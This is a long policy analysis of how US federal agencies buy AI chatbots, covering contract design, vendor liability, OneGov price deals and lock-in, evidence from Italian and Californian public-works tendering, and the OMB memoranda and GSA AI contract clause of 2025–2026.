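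Under a fixed-price contract, the vendor keeps whatever it saves. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the vendor's costs and adds a fee, so the vendor has little reason to save. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) modelled when each is better, inspired by private construction. In their model, a buyer can pay for a more complete design at the start or risk costly renegotiation later. Fixed prices suit simple projects, where the design can cover nearly everything. Cost-plus is better for complex projects, which will need changes, because the parties can agree on them with less bargaining.

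Suppose a fixed price would lead the chatbot's vendor to find $500,000 of savings over the contract, but each change to the chatbot would cost $100,000 in delay and bargaining. The fixed price is worthwhile if the agency expects fewer than five changes. An airport's document scanner might need two, but a benefits chatbot could easily need ten, because Congress changes the benefit rules, the vendor retires old models, and caseworkers find new uses for the chatbot.

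*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) found that the costs of renegotiating contract changes significantly affected bids for highway repair work. Contractors apparently expected these costs and raised their bids to cover them. If AI vendors do the same, an agency pays for renegotiation even when it chooses the lowest bid.

The choice of contract also affects safety. Under a fixed-price contract, every extra test reduces the vendor's profit. Under a cost-plus contract, the agency pays for the test, although it may also pay for tests that find nothing useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole that explains the use of cost-plus contracts partly by buyers' concern for quality. But cost-plus is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because a vendor with millions of customers has no obvious way to assign one agency a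 share of the model's cost. It would be easier to use for testing and maintenance done specifically for the contract.

### What a skipped test costs the vendor

The law can give a vendor another reason to be careful by making it pay for harm. Suppose skipping a set of tests before an update saves the vendor $2 million but raises the chance of a $100 million harm from 1% to 5%. Expected harm rises by $4 million, so the tests are worth doing.

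The vendor compares the $2 million cost of the tests with the increase in its own expected penalty if it skips them. Suppose the contract caps its liability at $25 million and there is a one-in-two chance that anyone can trace the harm to the vendor. Skipping the tests then raises the expected penalty from $125,000 to $625,000. That $500,000 increase is less than the cost of the tests, so the vendor skips them.

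| Most the vendor can owe | Chance of tracing the harm to it | Rise in expected penalty | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | One in two | $0.5 million | Skips |
| $25 million | Certain | $1 million | Skips |
| $100 million | One in two | $2 million | Indifferent |
| $100 million | Certain | $4 million | Tests |

In this example, neither better records of what the chatbot did nor removing the liability cap is enough on its own. A small vendor's assets may also limit what it can pay. If it owns only $25 million and has no insurance, it can't pay more than that, whatever the contract says.

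A vendor may also fear losing business. With the $25 million cap and a one-in-two chance of being found responsible for a failure, the vendor would be indifferent if being found responsible also cost it $75 million in future profits. A large AI company could well lose that much from a public scandal. It is less likely to lose that much if the failure is a run of wrong benefit decisions that only claimants notice, or if its customers can't easily leave.

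### The government contractor defence

A company that supplies the US government may escape some claims from injured people altogether. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but could not get out, and he drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) created what lawyers call the government contractor defence. It protects a manufacturer of military equipment from claims under state law for a defective design if three things are true:

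- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The Court reasoned that state law does not apply when it conflicts significantly with a federal interest. A company cannot build both the hatch the government ordered and the different one that state law would require.

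Reed Smith's *Government Contracts Litigation Reporter* (2008) notes that lower courts have since applied the defence to non-military products. The defence's legal basis remains controversial. No statute created it, and *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) recounts critics' point that Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, generally disliked such judge-made federal law.

The defence looks weak for a chatbot that an agency buys off the shelf. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. If their hatches happen to open outward, the government has shown no significant interest in that feature. Likewise, an agency that buys a standard chatbot on the vendor's usual terms has shown no interest in how the vendor trained it.

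A vendor would have a better argument if the agency had specified the feature that caused the harm. If officials ordered the vendor to remove a particular filter against misuse, the vendor warned them of the danger, and someone was later hurt because the filter was gone, the vendor could argue that the contract forbade the precaution that state law required. That argument would be harder to make if the contract only allowed "any lawful use", because permitting wide use of a system does not specify a precise design.

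The defence could also weaken two incentives for safety. An agency's detailed safety specifications may make the system safer but also give the vendor more protection from lawsuits. The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a vendor that never ran a test has no results from it to disclose. If the defence succeeded in the example above, claims from injured people would add nothing to the vendor's expected penalty, though the agency could still enforce its contract.

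### A dollar per agency

A vendor has less to fear from a dissatisfied agency if it would be expensive for the agency to leave. This problem, known as lock-in, became a concern with OneGov, a programme through which GSA, the central federal buyer, negotiates prices for the whole government. In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals* (Bell, 2025) reports that Anthropic offered Claude for a year at the same price and Google offered Gemini for $0.47. Microsoft made its Copilot assistant free to some customers for up to a year.

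The Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* gives the earlier contract price as $191 per user a year, which would have been $1.91 million a year for an agency with 10,000 users. Ask Sage, a smaller company that sells an AI platform, filed a formal protest within weeks.

One danger of such offers is what federal purchasing rules call "buying-in". The FAR's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) describes this as bidding below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss through later changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. Whether the AI companies did this depends on what they expected, which is difficult to prove. They could also have wanted publicity, or a chance to show agencies what their products could do.

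The offers spread AI quickly. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). In a paper on the deals, Tillipman warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She told an audience in summer 2026 that most people stay with a tool because switching is a nuisance.

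Suppose an agency wants its vendor to test a chatbot after every model change and share the results, which would cost the vendor $300,000 a year. Before adopting the chatbot, the agency can choose a rival that agrees to the testing. A year later, switching vendors would cost the agency $1 million in retraining and rebuilt workflows. The vendor can then refuse without losing the agency's business, unless the results are worth more than $1 million to the agency.

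A locked-in agency may also hesitate to withdraw a system it considers unsafe. FedScoop cites a survey in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved. Security might get worse if staff who lost an approved chatbot began pasting claimants' details into personal accounts.

#### What happened at renewal

The three deals were due to end on 30 September 2026, and each company took a different path:

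- **OpenAI** agreed to a 27-month deal from 1 October with a 50% discount. Agencies now pay for the text the models process, measured in units called tokens, with no minimum order.
- **Anthropic** extended its old offer by a month and then agreed to a 40% discount on a similar basis, as reported by Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.
- **Google** extended its $0.47 offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027, according to Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

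These discounts suggest GSA still had some bargaining power over price, though half price is a steep increase for an agency that had been paying a dollar. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA's documents, adds that OpenAI must report usage and savings and that the parties will review progress after a year.

The renewals offer less evidence of bargaining power over safety. In its announcement of the OpenAI deal, GSA (2026) listed price, access and training, along with AI terms "to help safeguard government data". It did not mention any new duty to test the models or share results. GSA may not have asked for one, but nobody has published a record of the negotiations to confirm this. GSA has also drafted a broader AI clause. *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026) credits it with addressing weak exit rights and insufficient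 authority to test.

The clearest sign of lock-in comes from the Department of Health and Human Services, which gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, with the cheap deal about to end, the department announced that it would buy Claude without competition for an interim period. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, though these included chat, drafting and summarising, which several companies offer. Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. The department plans a competition later, and one of its own agencies began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. But that move followed a government-wide ban on Anthropic, so it shows that an agency can start to switch under orders, not that it would switch because of a disappointing safety test.

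Elsa may also have been easier to move to another model because the chatbot staff use is separate from the model behind it. To make such moves easier, the Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group, wants agencies to keep their data and software portable between models, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). Portability makes an agency's threat to leave a vendor more believable, though the agency must still test each new model.

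An agency that pays by use, with no minimum order, can move some of its work to a rival without first paying to leave a large contract. But a vendor that charges by the token earns more from long answers, whether or not they help anyone. According to Wilkinson, the research firm Gartner warns that costs are hard to predict because vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens. If safety checks add to the bill, an agency with a tight budget may turn them off itself.

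## What has competitive tendering done to quality and safety elsewhere?

Economists have tested several of these predictions on road repairs and power lines, where public buyers keep records of prices, dates and defects for thousands of contracts. In these studies, "safety" means worker safety on building sites. The nearest counterpart to an AI system's reliability is whether a road opens on time or a neighbourhood keeps its electricity.

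### When Turin moved to the lowest price

In the early 2000s, Italian rules for most public works worth less than about €5 million required buyers to reject the cheapest offers automatically, as unrealistically low. Firms offered discounts on a published maximum price, and the contract went to a discount near the middle of the range. For example, if ten firms offered discounts of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 26 and 40%, the buyer would set aside the highest and lowest and average the rest, which gives 19%. It would then average the discounts above 19%, again without the highest, which gives 23%. The highest discount below 23% would win, so the contract would go to the firm offering 22%, and the offers of 24, 26 and 40% would be rejected.

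To win, a firm had to guess what the other firms would guess, so the winner was chosen almost at random. Italy had unintentionally adopted something close to the lottery that Manelli and Vincent's model favours when a buyer cannot see quality. The method also encouraged collusion. In January 2003, after a case involving about 95 firms and eight alleged cartels, the city of Turin began awarding contracts to the firm with the lowest credible bid. The county of Turin followed two months later. The national government then challenged both reforms in court, which deterred other cities and counties from copying them.

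Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, measured how results changed in Turin and subtracted the change over the same years at similar buyers in northern Italy that had kept the old method. The contracts were mostly simple roadworks.

In the city, winning discounts rose by about 13% of the maximum price. But cost overruns also rose, by about 6% of the maximum price, and delays grew by about 28% of the time the contract allowed. On a road job with a maximum price of €1 million and a deadline of 200 days, the city would have signed a contract for €130,000 less, then paid €60,000 more in overruns and received the road 56 days later.

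The county saved less, about 8%, and its overruns and delays rose only about a third as much, which could have been chance. It also took longer to check whether low bids were credible. Its engineers could ask a bidder to justify a price and reject the bid if the answer was poor. The new method added 35 to 59 days between opening the bids and naming a winner in the county, compared with 24 to 34 in the city. Decarolis thinks this checking protected the county, though he mentions other possible explanations, such as the county's greater reliance on state money, which left it less room to pay for overruns.

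The evidence that prices fell is much stronger than the evidence that performance got worse. The increases in overruns and delays are not statistically significant in several of Decarolis's own checks, and he had no data on the quality of the finished roads. But two older American studies that he cites also suggest worse performance. In one, which covered 93 long-term electricity supply contracts, price auctions raised the probability of a breach by 50% compared with negotiation.

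Even with the extras included, Turin's final costs fell by about 8% of the maximum price, so a buyer who cared only about money would have made the switch. That figure excludes the cost of the delays to drivers.

More bidders did not mean stronger competition. The city's tenders drew an average of 60 bids under the old method and 8 under the new one, yet prices fell. The old method was nearly a lottery, so firms had little reason to stay out.

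Checking bids is also easier for some buyers than for others. From late 2008, Italy required buyers to award works contracts above €1 million on lowest price. Small buyers complained that they lacked the staff to check bids properly, and the time needed to award a contract seems to have grown about twice as much for buyers forced to switch as for those that had switched by choice. The government restored the old method in 2011. Decarolis recommends a central office that checks bids for many buyers, because the main cost is employing engineers and lawyers, however few bids they check.

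### Paying for speed as well as price

Some American highway departments score bids on price and time together. Suppose a department values each day of roadworks at $12,000, the cost of the delay to drivers. One contractor bids $10.0 million and 200 days, and another bids $10.4 million and 150 days. The first bid counts as $12.4 million and the second as $12.2 million, so the faster contractor wins despite the higher price. Penalties for finishing late discourage contractors from promising a date they cannot meet.

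*Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) examined more than 1,300 projects that the California Department of Transportation awarded between 2003 and 2008, some by scoring bids on both price and completion time and others on price alone. Contractors finished the scored projects 30–40% faster than otherwise similar ones. These projects cost more, but the time saved was worth more to commuters than the extra cost. Based on a model of contractors' costs, the paper estimated that switching every contract to the best version of this scoring method would have brought a gain of $1.14 billion, nearly 22% of the contracts' total value.

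The estimate of $1.14 billion depends on contractors bidding as the model assumes. The faster completion was observed more directly, although California did not choose the scored projects at random. Neither figure measures how well the contractors built the roads, and a bonus for speed can lead contractors to neglect workmanship, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's home renovation example.

Lewis and Bajari also studied contractors in Minnesota in *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, using daily records of the hours that contractors planned and worked. They found evidence of moral hazard: contractors chose how fast to work based on their own costs, not those of drivers. They estimated that better-designed time incentives would bring large gains without exposing contractors to much more risk.

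Scoring is also common in Europe, where buyers used price and quality together to award 57% of public contracts above €150,000 in 2021 (Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023, *Bidding on price and quality*). The paper's laboratory experiment suggests that scoring loses part of its theoretical advantage when real people bid.

Participants played sellers in pairs. Each seller offered a quality q and a price p, and the one with the higher score, calculated as 50 + 2q − p, won. Supplying quality q cost a seller q²/4θ, where θ was that seller's efficiency. Each extra unit of quality added two points, which let a seller raise its price by 2 and keep the same score. A seller therefore did best to add quality until the next unit cost 2, at q = 4θ. A seller with an efficiency of 10 should have offered a quality of 40, whatever price it planned to ask.

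Many offers were some way from the best choice. Bids were more erratic than in contests on price or quality alone, the less efficient seller won more often than theory predicts, and the buyer gained less. Fixing the quality and having sellers compete on price was the worst method for the buyer, as theory predicts. But fixing the price and having sellers compete only on quality did as well as the full scoring rule. European law allows such contests, and calls for research grants often work this way. Camboni and colleagues found a similar unexplained spread in the number of days that California's contractors bid, which suggests that bidders outside the laboratory are confused too.

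Another experiment shows that the weights given to price and quality can strongly affect who wins. In *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*, Albano, Cipollone and colleagues gave each of 90 students acting as suppliers a fixed quality level and let them choose only their price. The supplier able to offer the highest score won 95% of the time when quality carried two thirds of the weight, but 43% of the time when price did.

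The change in weights also changed which supplier was best placed to win, from the one with the highest quality when quality had more weight to one with about a third of the maximum quality when price had more weight. A buyer who put more weight on price would have favoured mediocre quality even if every bidder had made the best possible offer.

### A utility that rated its contractors

The most direct evidence on safety comes from Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water in and around Rome. After fatal accidents among workers on its electricity network, Acea drew up a list of 136 items that its engineers could inspect on contractors' worksites. The engineers marked 51 as closely related to safety, including helmets, fencing, fire extinguishers and the grounding of equipment. These safety items made up about 28 of the 33 items that a typical audit covered.

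The new audits began in October 2007. In December, Acea told its contractors that the results would soon help decide who won contracts. Each contractor would get a rating based on the share of items it had passed in the previous 12 months, with more weight on important items. The rating would count for 25% of the score in future tenders, and price for 75%.

*Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) analyses nearly 9,000 audits of 73 contractors over ten years. Before the announcement, contractors complied with about 25% of the items inspected. Compliance passed 80% before Acea held its first tender under the new rule, and later settled at around 90%. The table shows the share of inspected items that passed in four safety-related categories.

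| Category | Before the announcement | After it | During scored tenders (2010–11) | Afterwards, to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective and emergency equipment, supervisors | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Fencing and warning signs | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Safe working practices | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Staff identification and qualifications | 32% | 67% | 91% | 96% |

Contractors seem to have responded to the rating, not just to being watched. Before the announcement, they were less likely to pass the items that would later carry more weight, but afterwards they were more likely to pass them. Acea chose both the sites and the teams of inspectors at random, so a contractor could not easily prepare for a visit or befriend its inspector.

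In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a rating can also lead contractors to neglect whatever the list leaves out. Andreyanov and colleagues looked for this and found that delays and cost overruns, which were not on the list, did not get worse. Acea's power cuts became rarer and shorter relative to those of other Italian utilities, which reduced the time without power by about 43 minutes per customer a year. Its water service, which did not use the ratings, showed no similar improvement.

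#### Did prices rise?

The main estimates show no statistically significant change in what Acea paid, compared with similar buyers. Discounts grew at first, as contractors competed for jobs that would let them earn a rating, then shrank once nearly all of them had a good one. Only Acea made the change, so anything else that happened there around that time could distort the result. Some alternative tests suggest a modest price rise, and the worst-case estimate is that Acea paid about €2.2 million more a year.

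The large increase in care cost surprisingly little. The researchers attribute this to differences in contractors' costs and in their ability to do good work. When only price counts, a careless contractor with low costs can win and keep a comfortable profit. Counting ratings too makes careful firms with higher costs stronger competitors, so the careless contractor has to accept a smaller profit. In their model, fitted to 34 of the scored tenders, the winner's profit falls by about 12%. Acea's managers gave a simpler explanation, that contractors had become better organised.

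The value of the safety gain is less certain because Andreyanov and colleagues did not measure injuries. They used an engineers' rule of thumb that one death occurs for every 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses, and estimated that the reform prevented 0.54 to 0.82 fatal accidents a year. They valued this reduction at €3.5 million to €5.3 million.

That estimate looks too high. The researchers' own search of local newspapers found four deaths on Acea's jobs in 15 years, or about 0.27 a year. Even preventing all of them would be worth only about €0.4 million a year at the researchers' lowest value for a life, €1.62 million. Newspapers may have missed some deaths, and the figure leaves out injuries. Still, the financial case for the reform rests mostly on the reduction in power cuts, which the researchers valued at €6.6 million a year.

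#### Why Acea stopped

Acea held only 36 tenders under the new rule. Contractors disliked it, and European law was a problem because buyers are generally supposed to score the offer, not the firm making it. New managers went back to price-only tenders in June 2011, but they kept the audits and let inspectors stop work until a contractor had fixed any serious violation. Compliance stayed high for years afterwards.

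The ratings probably caused the first large improvement, because it closely followed the announcement and came before inspectors could stop work. They don't fully explain why the improvement lasted. Acea found that it could do without the scoring formula, which is a reason for other buyers not to copy the formula without the inspections.

Ratings can also shut out new firms, which have no record. Acea planned for this by giving any firm with fewer than seven audits in the past year the average rating of the other bidders. Of the 70 firms that had bid before the announcement, 36 did not bid again. They left gradually, however, and the average tender still drew about 11 bids.

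Since a 1994 law, the United States has recorded contractors' performance for use in later awards. Acea's result supports the general idea, but it is weaker evidence about ratings that an official writes from memory at the end of a contract, because Acea's inspectors marked specific items as passed or failed, on site, many times a year.

### Discretion and skill

Officials can use what they know about a supplier formally, through ratings, or less formally, if they are allowed to choose which firms to invite to bid. International bodies such as the World Bank generally recommend open auctions over invitation-only bidding, to increase competition and reduce corruption.

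Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo question this advice in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*. Without discretion, an official cannot build a relationship with a good supplier in which the prospect of more work keeps the supplier careful. An open auction also doesn't necessarily prevent corruption. If nobody checks the work afterwards, a supplier can win fairly and then bribe an official to accept a poor job.

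They tested this on Italian public works by comparing contracts just below the value at which open auctions became compulsory with those just above it. Where officials could choose whom to invite, the same firms won more often, but the results they could measure were no worse. Andreyanov and colleagues list this study among five recent ones, from different countries, that all found benefits from discretion, and conclude that procurement rules tend to allow too little of it.

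Hungary is a counterexample. The economist Ferenc Szucs studied a reform there that let agencies avoid open auctions for contracts below a certain value and choose which firms could bid. Prices rose, and less productive firms won. Many agencies also appeared to set estimated contract values just under the limit to avoid auctions.

The earlier example of two vendors, each equally likely to be careful or careless, helps explain how both results can be true. An official who chooses between them pays 8 for a system worth 14 or 6.

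| Who chooses the vendor | Agency's average gain |
|---|---|
| An honest official who can tell the vendors apart | 4 |
| An honest official who can't | 2 |
| An official who always picks a careless friend | −2 |
| The lowest bid | 0.75 |

If every official is either the first kind or the third, giving them discretion works better than taking the lowest bid once about 46% of them are honest. If the honest ones cannot tell the vendors apart, the figure rises to about 69%. Discretion therefore works best where officials know the market and someone checks how they use their discretion. Acea gave its inspectors considerable power but rotated them at random.

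The skill of purchasing officials affects how contracts turn out, even when nobody is corrupt. Decarolis and four other economists studied US federal offices that buy services and construction work. More competent offices might get easier contracts, so the researchers used the deaths of certain employees as chance variation in competence. Greater competence led to shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. This is discouraging for AI purchasing, because officials told GAO that they had trouble finding data scientists.

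### From roadworks to AI

The results apply best to properties that an agency can count, as a highway department counts days. For the benefits chatbot, these include the share of correct answers and the hours of downtime. If the agency gives both significant weight when scoring bids, vendors will probably offer chatbots that answer more accurately and are down less often, and California's experience suggests that the improvement can be worth a higher price.

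Security and behaviour within intended bounds are harder to count, but Acea's method could partly substitute for counting them. Its inspectors checked for precautions, such as a fence around a hole, rather than measuring how likely an accident was. An auditor could likewise check whether a vendor had repeated its tests after changing the model, kept a log of the chatbot's actions, and fixed a reported security flaw by the agreed date. Contractors in Rome improved quickly on checks like these.

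However, the electrical industry has long experience of which precautions prevent deaths, and we know much less about which ones keep an AI system within its limits. A vendor could satisfy every item on such a list and still supply a system that takes actions nobody authorised. Turin knew within months that a road was late, but an agency might not discover unauthorised actions for a long time.

Acea also bought similar work repeatedly, awarding about 43 contracts a year. Few agencies buy that many chatbots. Pooling vendors' records across the government would help, though a vendor's record with an airport document scanner may be a poor guide to how it would run a benefits chatbot.

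Most of Acea's contractors could buy helmets or put up signs within a month. A general-purpose AI model is much harder to change for one tender. Albano and colleagues had this sort of product in mind when they treated each seller's quality as fixed. Their example was the hospital scanner, which a manufacturer designs for worldwide sales, not for one hospital's tender. With such products, the scoring rule mainly decides which existing product wins, and a heavy weight on price can favour a worse one.

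Unrealistically low bids would also be harder to detect. Italian engineers estimate what a road should cost by multiplying quantities of labour and materials by official list prices. An agency has no such list for a general-purpose model. It can see that $1 is less than the service costs to run, but it cannot easily tell whether a bid of $300,000 leaves enough money for testing.

Resistance to misuse is the property that least resembles anything in these studies. Acea and its contractors could agree that a missing helmet was a fault, but agencies and AI companies disagree about what counts as misuse.

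## What do current rules for buying AI reward and forbid?

American purchasing rules now require AI vendors to protect government data, hand over documents and make some effort at factual accuracy. They do much less to address whether people can misuse a system or whether it might act without authority. Most of the federal requirements come from three OMB memoranda and a contract clause that GSA revised twice in 2026 before it took effect in October.

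### Two memoranda on using and buying AI

OMB issued the first two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, the purchasing memorandum, governs how they buy it.

Under M-25-21, an agency must test a high-impact system before using it, write an impact assessment, and monitor the system afterwards. The tests must reflect likely real-world results. If the agency has no access to the model or its data, it can test the system by sending it questions and checking the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

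These duties fall on the agency and mainly concern reliability for the people affected. A vendor still has some reason to help, because the benefits agency can put a chatbot into service sooner if the vendor supplies good test results. But the vendor loses that reason if the agency never labels the chatbot high-impact, as happened with VA GPT.

M-25-22, which covers contracts, bars vendors from using non-public government data to train their commercial models unless the agency explicitly consents. This protects the confidentiality of claimants' files, which is part of security, but an auditor could confirm compliance only with access to the vendor's records. Agencies must also seek terms that let them monitor the system's performance and move their data to another vendor. Portability affects safety only through the agency's bargaining power, but it is easy to verify, since the agency can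 export its records and try loading them into a rival's product.

Both memoranda also favour AI developed in the United States. That preference may reduce the risk of foreign tampering, but it gives an American vendor no reason to make its system harder to attack.

### "Truth-seeking" and neutrality

The third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "unbiased AI principles" for large language models that agencies buy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes both. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

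The truth-seeking principle overlaps with reliability, and an agency can test part of it. The benefits agency could ask the chatbot 100 questions, including 20 with no settled answer, and count how many of its answers to those 20 mention the uncertainty. Neutrality is much harder to verify because officials and vendors may disagree about which answers are ideological. The executive order partly avoids this problem by letting vendors comply through disclosure, such as by showing the agency the standing instructions they give the model.

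M-26-04 requires mostly documents. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model's design and limits, guidance for users, and a way for them to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. These documents can also help an agency judge other properties. An acceptable-use policy, for example, shows which uses the vendor forbids, though it isn't evidence that the system prevents them.

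The Pentagon applied the principles to its own purchasing on 20 October 2026. A memorandum from John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, gave officials three templates. One is for choosing how much information to demand, another lists the documents for bidders to submit, and the third provides contract wording. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but officials can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

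According to Harper, the guidance suggests making the documents a formal part of each proposal. A vendor could then lose a contract by leaving them out, and officials can check for a missing document in minutes. The guidance also acknowledges that vendors further from the model's developer usually have less information to give. A small company reselling another firm's model may therefore struggle to complete its proposal, even if that model is as truthful as any other on offer.

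### A ban on refusals

In March 2026 GSA published the first draft of clause 552.239-7001 for its contracts. Ramish and Colson (2026), in *1st AI Acquisition Regulation Raises Contractor Concerns*, call it the first acquisition regulation clause specifically addressing AI systems. The clause would reach vendors that sell to many agencies through GSA's catalogue.

The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", much as the Pentagon had demanded in January. The AI "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would also override any conflicting vendor terms.

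To keep its government business, a vendor might therefore have had to switch off some of its protections against misuse. Contractors' lawyers objected. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that the ban could override developers' built-in safety guardrails, and noted that GSA had not defined "discretionary policies".

Tillipman argued that the ban could also make answers less reliable. Companies often have a system decline medical or legal questions because it may give a confident wrong answer. A benefits chatbot might likewise decline to predict whether a claimant's appeal will succeed. Under the draft, the vendor could have broken the ban by keeping that refusal, or broken the separate requirement for truthful answers by removing it. The draft did not distinguish such refusals from those that only protect a company's reputation, which could be removed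 without harming accuracy.

GSA limited the ban by saying that vendors need not retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. This gave vendors that wanted to keep a usage limit an incentive to train it into the model rather than put it in a separate filter, even though a filter is easier to inspect and adjust.

#### What else the March draft contained

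The same draft had several terms that would help an agency protect itself:

- The government could run its own automated tests on the system at any time, in the form its staff actually used.
- The vendor had to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails.
- Before replacing a model, the vendor had to make a reasonable effort to give the agency access to the new one, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor.
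- A system that worked in several steps had to give a summary of them, including the sources it had searched.

The last of these is the closest the draft came to requiring a system to stay within its intended bounds. If the benefits chatbot changed a claimant's address, a caseworker could use the summary to see which steps led to the change. This would help the agency discover an unauthorised action but not prevent one.

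Some of these protections were weaker than they looked, because an agency and a vendor could agree to change the terms on licensing, privacy, portability and model updates for a particular order. They could therefore have dropped the ban on refusals, but also the duty to report weaker guardrails. They could not change the neutrality principles or the government's testing rights.

The draft also required a vendor to pay the reasonable costs of taking its system out of service if an agency terminated the contract because the vendor had broken the unbiased AI principles. The executive order requires this term. The draft set no specific charge for other kinds of failure, such as a chatbot leaking files or taking unauthorised actions, though the agency would still have had its ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

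Confidentiality could also conflict with other safety properties. The draft required "eyes off" handling of government data and allowed human review only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. That makes a vendor's employee less likely to read a claimant's medical history. It may also stop the vendor from noticing that someone is misusing the chatbot or that its answers have worsened.

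### What survived into the final clause

GSA published a second draft on 17 June that dropped the ban on refusals, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists new protections for vendors, including an exception for trade secrets when the government asks for documents, and written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government terminates a contract for cause.

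After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA announced the final text on 28 September. It issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to purchasing rules that an agency can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its catalogue contracts in November. It stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation, under the general rules for such changes in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026).

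Officials can also add the clause to existing contracts, but they must give the vendor something in return. The date therefore matters for large agreements. OpenAI's 27-month deal began on 1 October, when the clause was still optional.

The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and similar products built on large language models. It also covers office software in which a language model is a material feature, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This closes part of the gap that M-25-22 left by exempting common commercial products with embedded AI. The clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, which meets an objection from vendors. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, had asked GSA to leave out incidental uses of AI and confine the clause to AI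 that contractors sell as a priced product.

The clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies. But without the ban on refusals, a vendor's limit on surveillance, for example, no longer conflicts with the clause just because it makes the system refuse a lawful request. GSA no longer penalises this kind of protection against misuse, but it does not reward it.

#### The right to test

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a clause in which the government "reserves the right" to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". Because the list includes safety, an agency could test how well the benefits chatbot resists attempts to extract another claimant's file. But the clause does not require any agency to run such a test, and a vendor that expects none has little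 reason to prepare for one.

Tillipman supported government testing but criticised the March draft for letting the government keep its methods secret. Secrecy is meant to stop vendors from training their systems to pass a published test, but an agency can prevent this by hiding only the questions. If it tells vendors that it will test for leaks of personal data, they can work on preventing leaks in general. If it also hides what it is testing for, they have to guess where to spend their money, as they do in a tender with secret scoring weights.

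#### Seven days' notice

A vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes output materially more biased, or degrades performance. This is the only duty in the clause that directly concerns both resistance to misuse and behaviour within bounds. It helps with moral hazard, because a vendor that removes a filter to save money and doesn't report it breaches its contract.

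The notice can still arrive after the change, and a benefits chatbot that answers 200,000 questions a year answers about 3,800 in a week. In the March draft, the seven days began only when the vendor identified the problem. A vendor that replaced a model without testing it might therefore never identify a weaker guardrail, and so never have to give notice. A duty to repeat a fixed set of tests after every change would remove the advantage of not testing. An auditor could also verify compliance more easily, by checking whether the results exist.

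#### Suspension and a cap on costs

The June draft let the government suspend use of a system until the vendor had fixed its performance problems. The final clause allows suspension "at any time". An agency that suspects its chatbot of taking unauthorised actions can therefore stop using it without first proving that it did, which is valuable because such behaviour is so hard to verify. But an official could also suspend a system for reasons unrelated to safety, and a vendor cannot protect itself from that by running more tests.

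If the government terminates an order for cause, the final clause caps what the vendor owes for decommissioning at 25% of the order's value. Suppose the benefits agency has a $1.3 million order and removing the chatbot costs $500,000. The vendor would pay at most $325,000 and the agency would pay the other $175,000. Agencies placed some orders for $1 in 2025, and the cap on an order of that size would be 25 cents.

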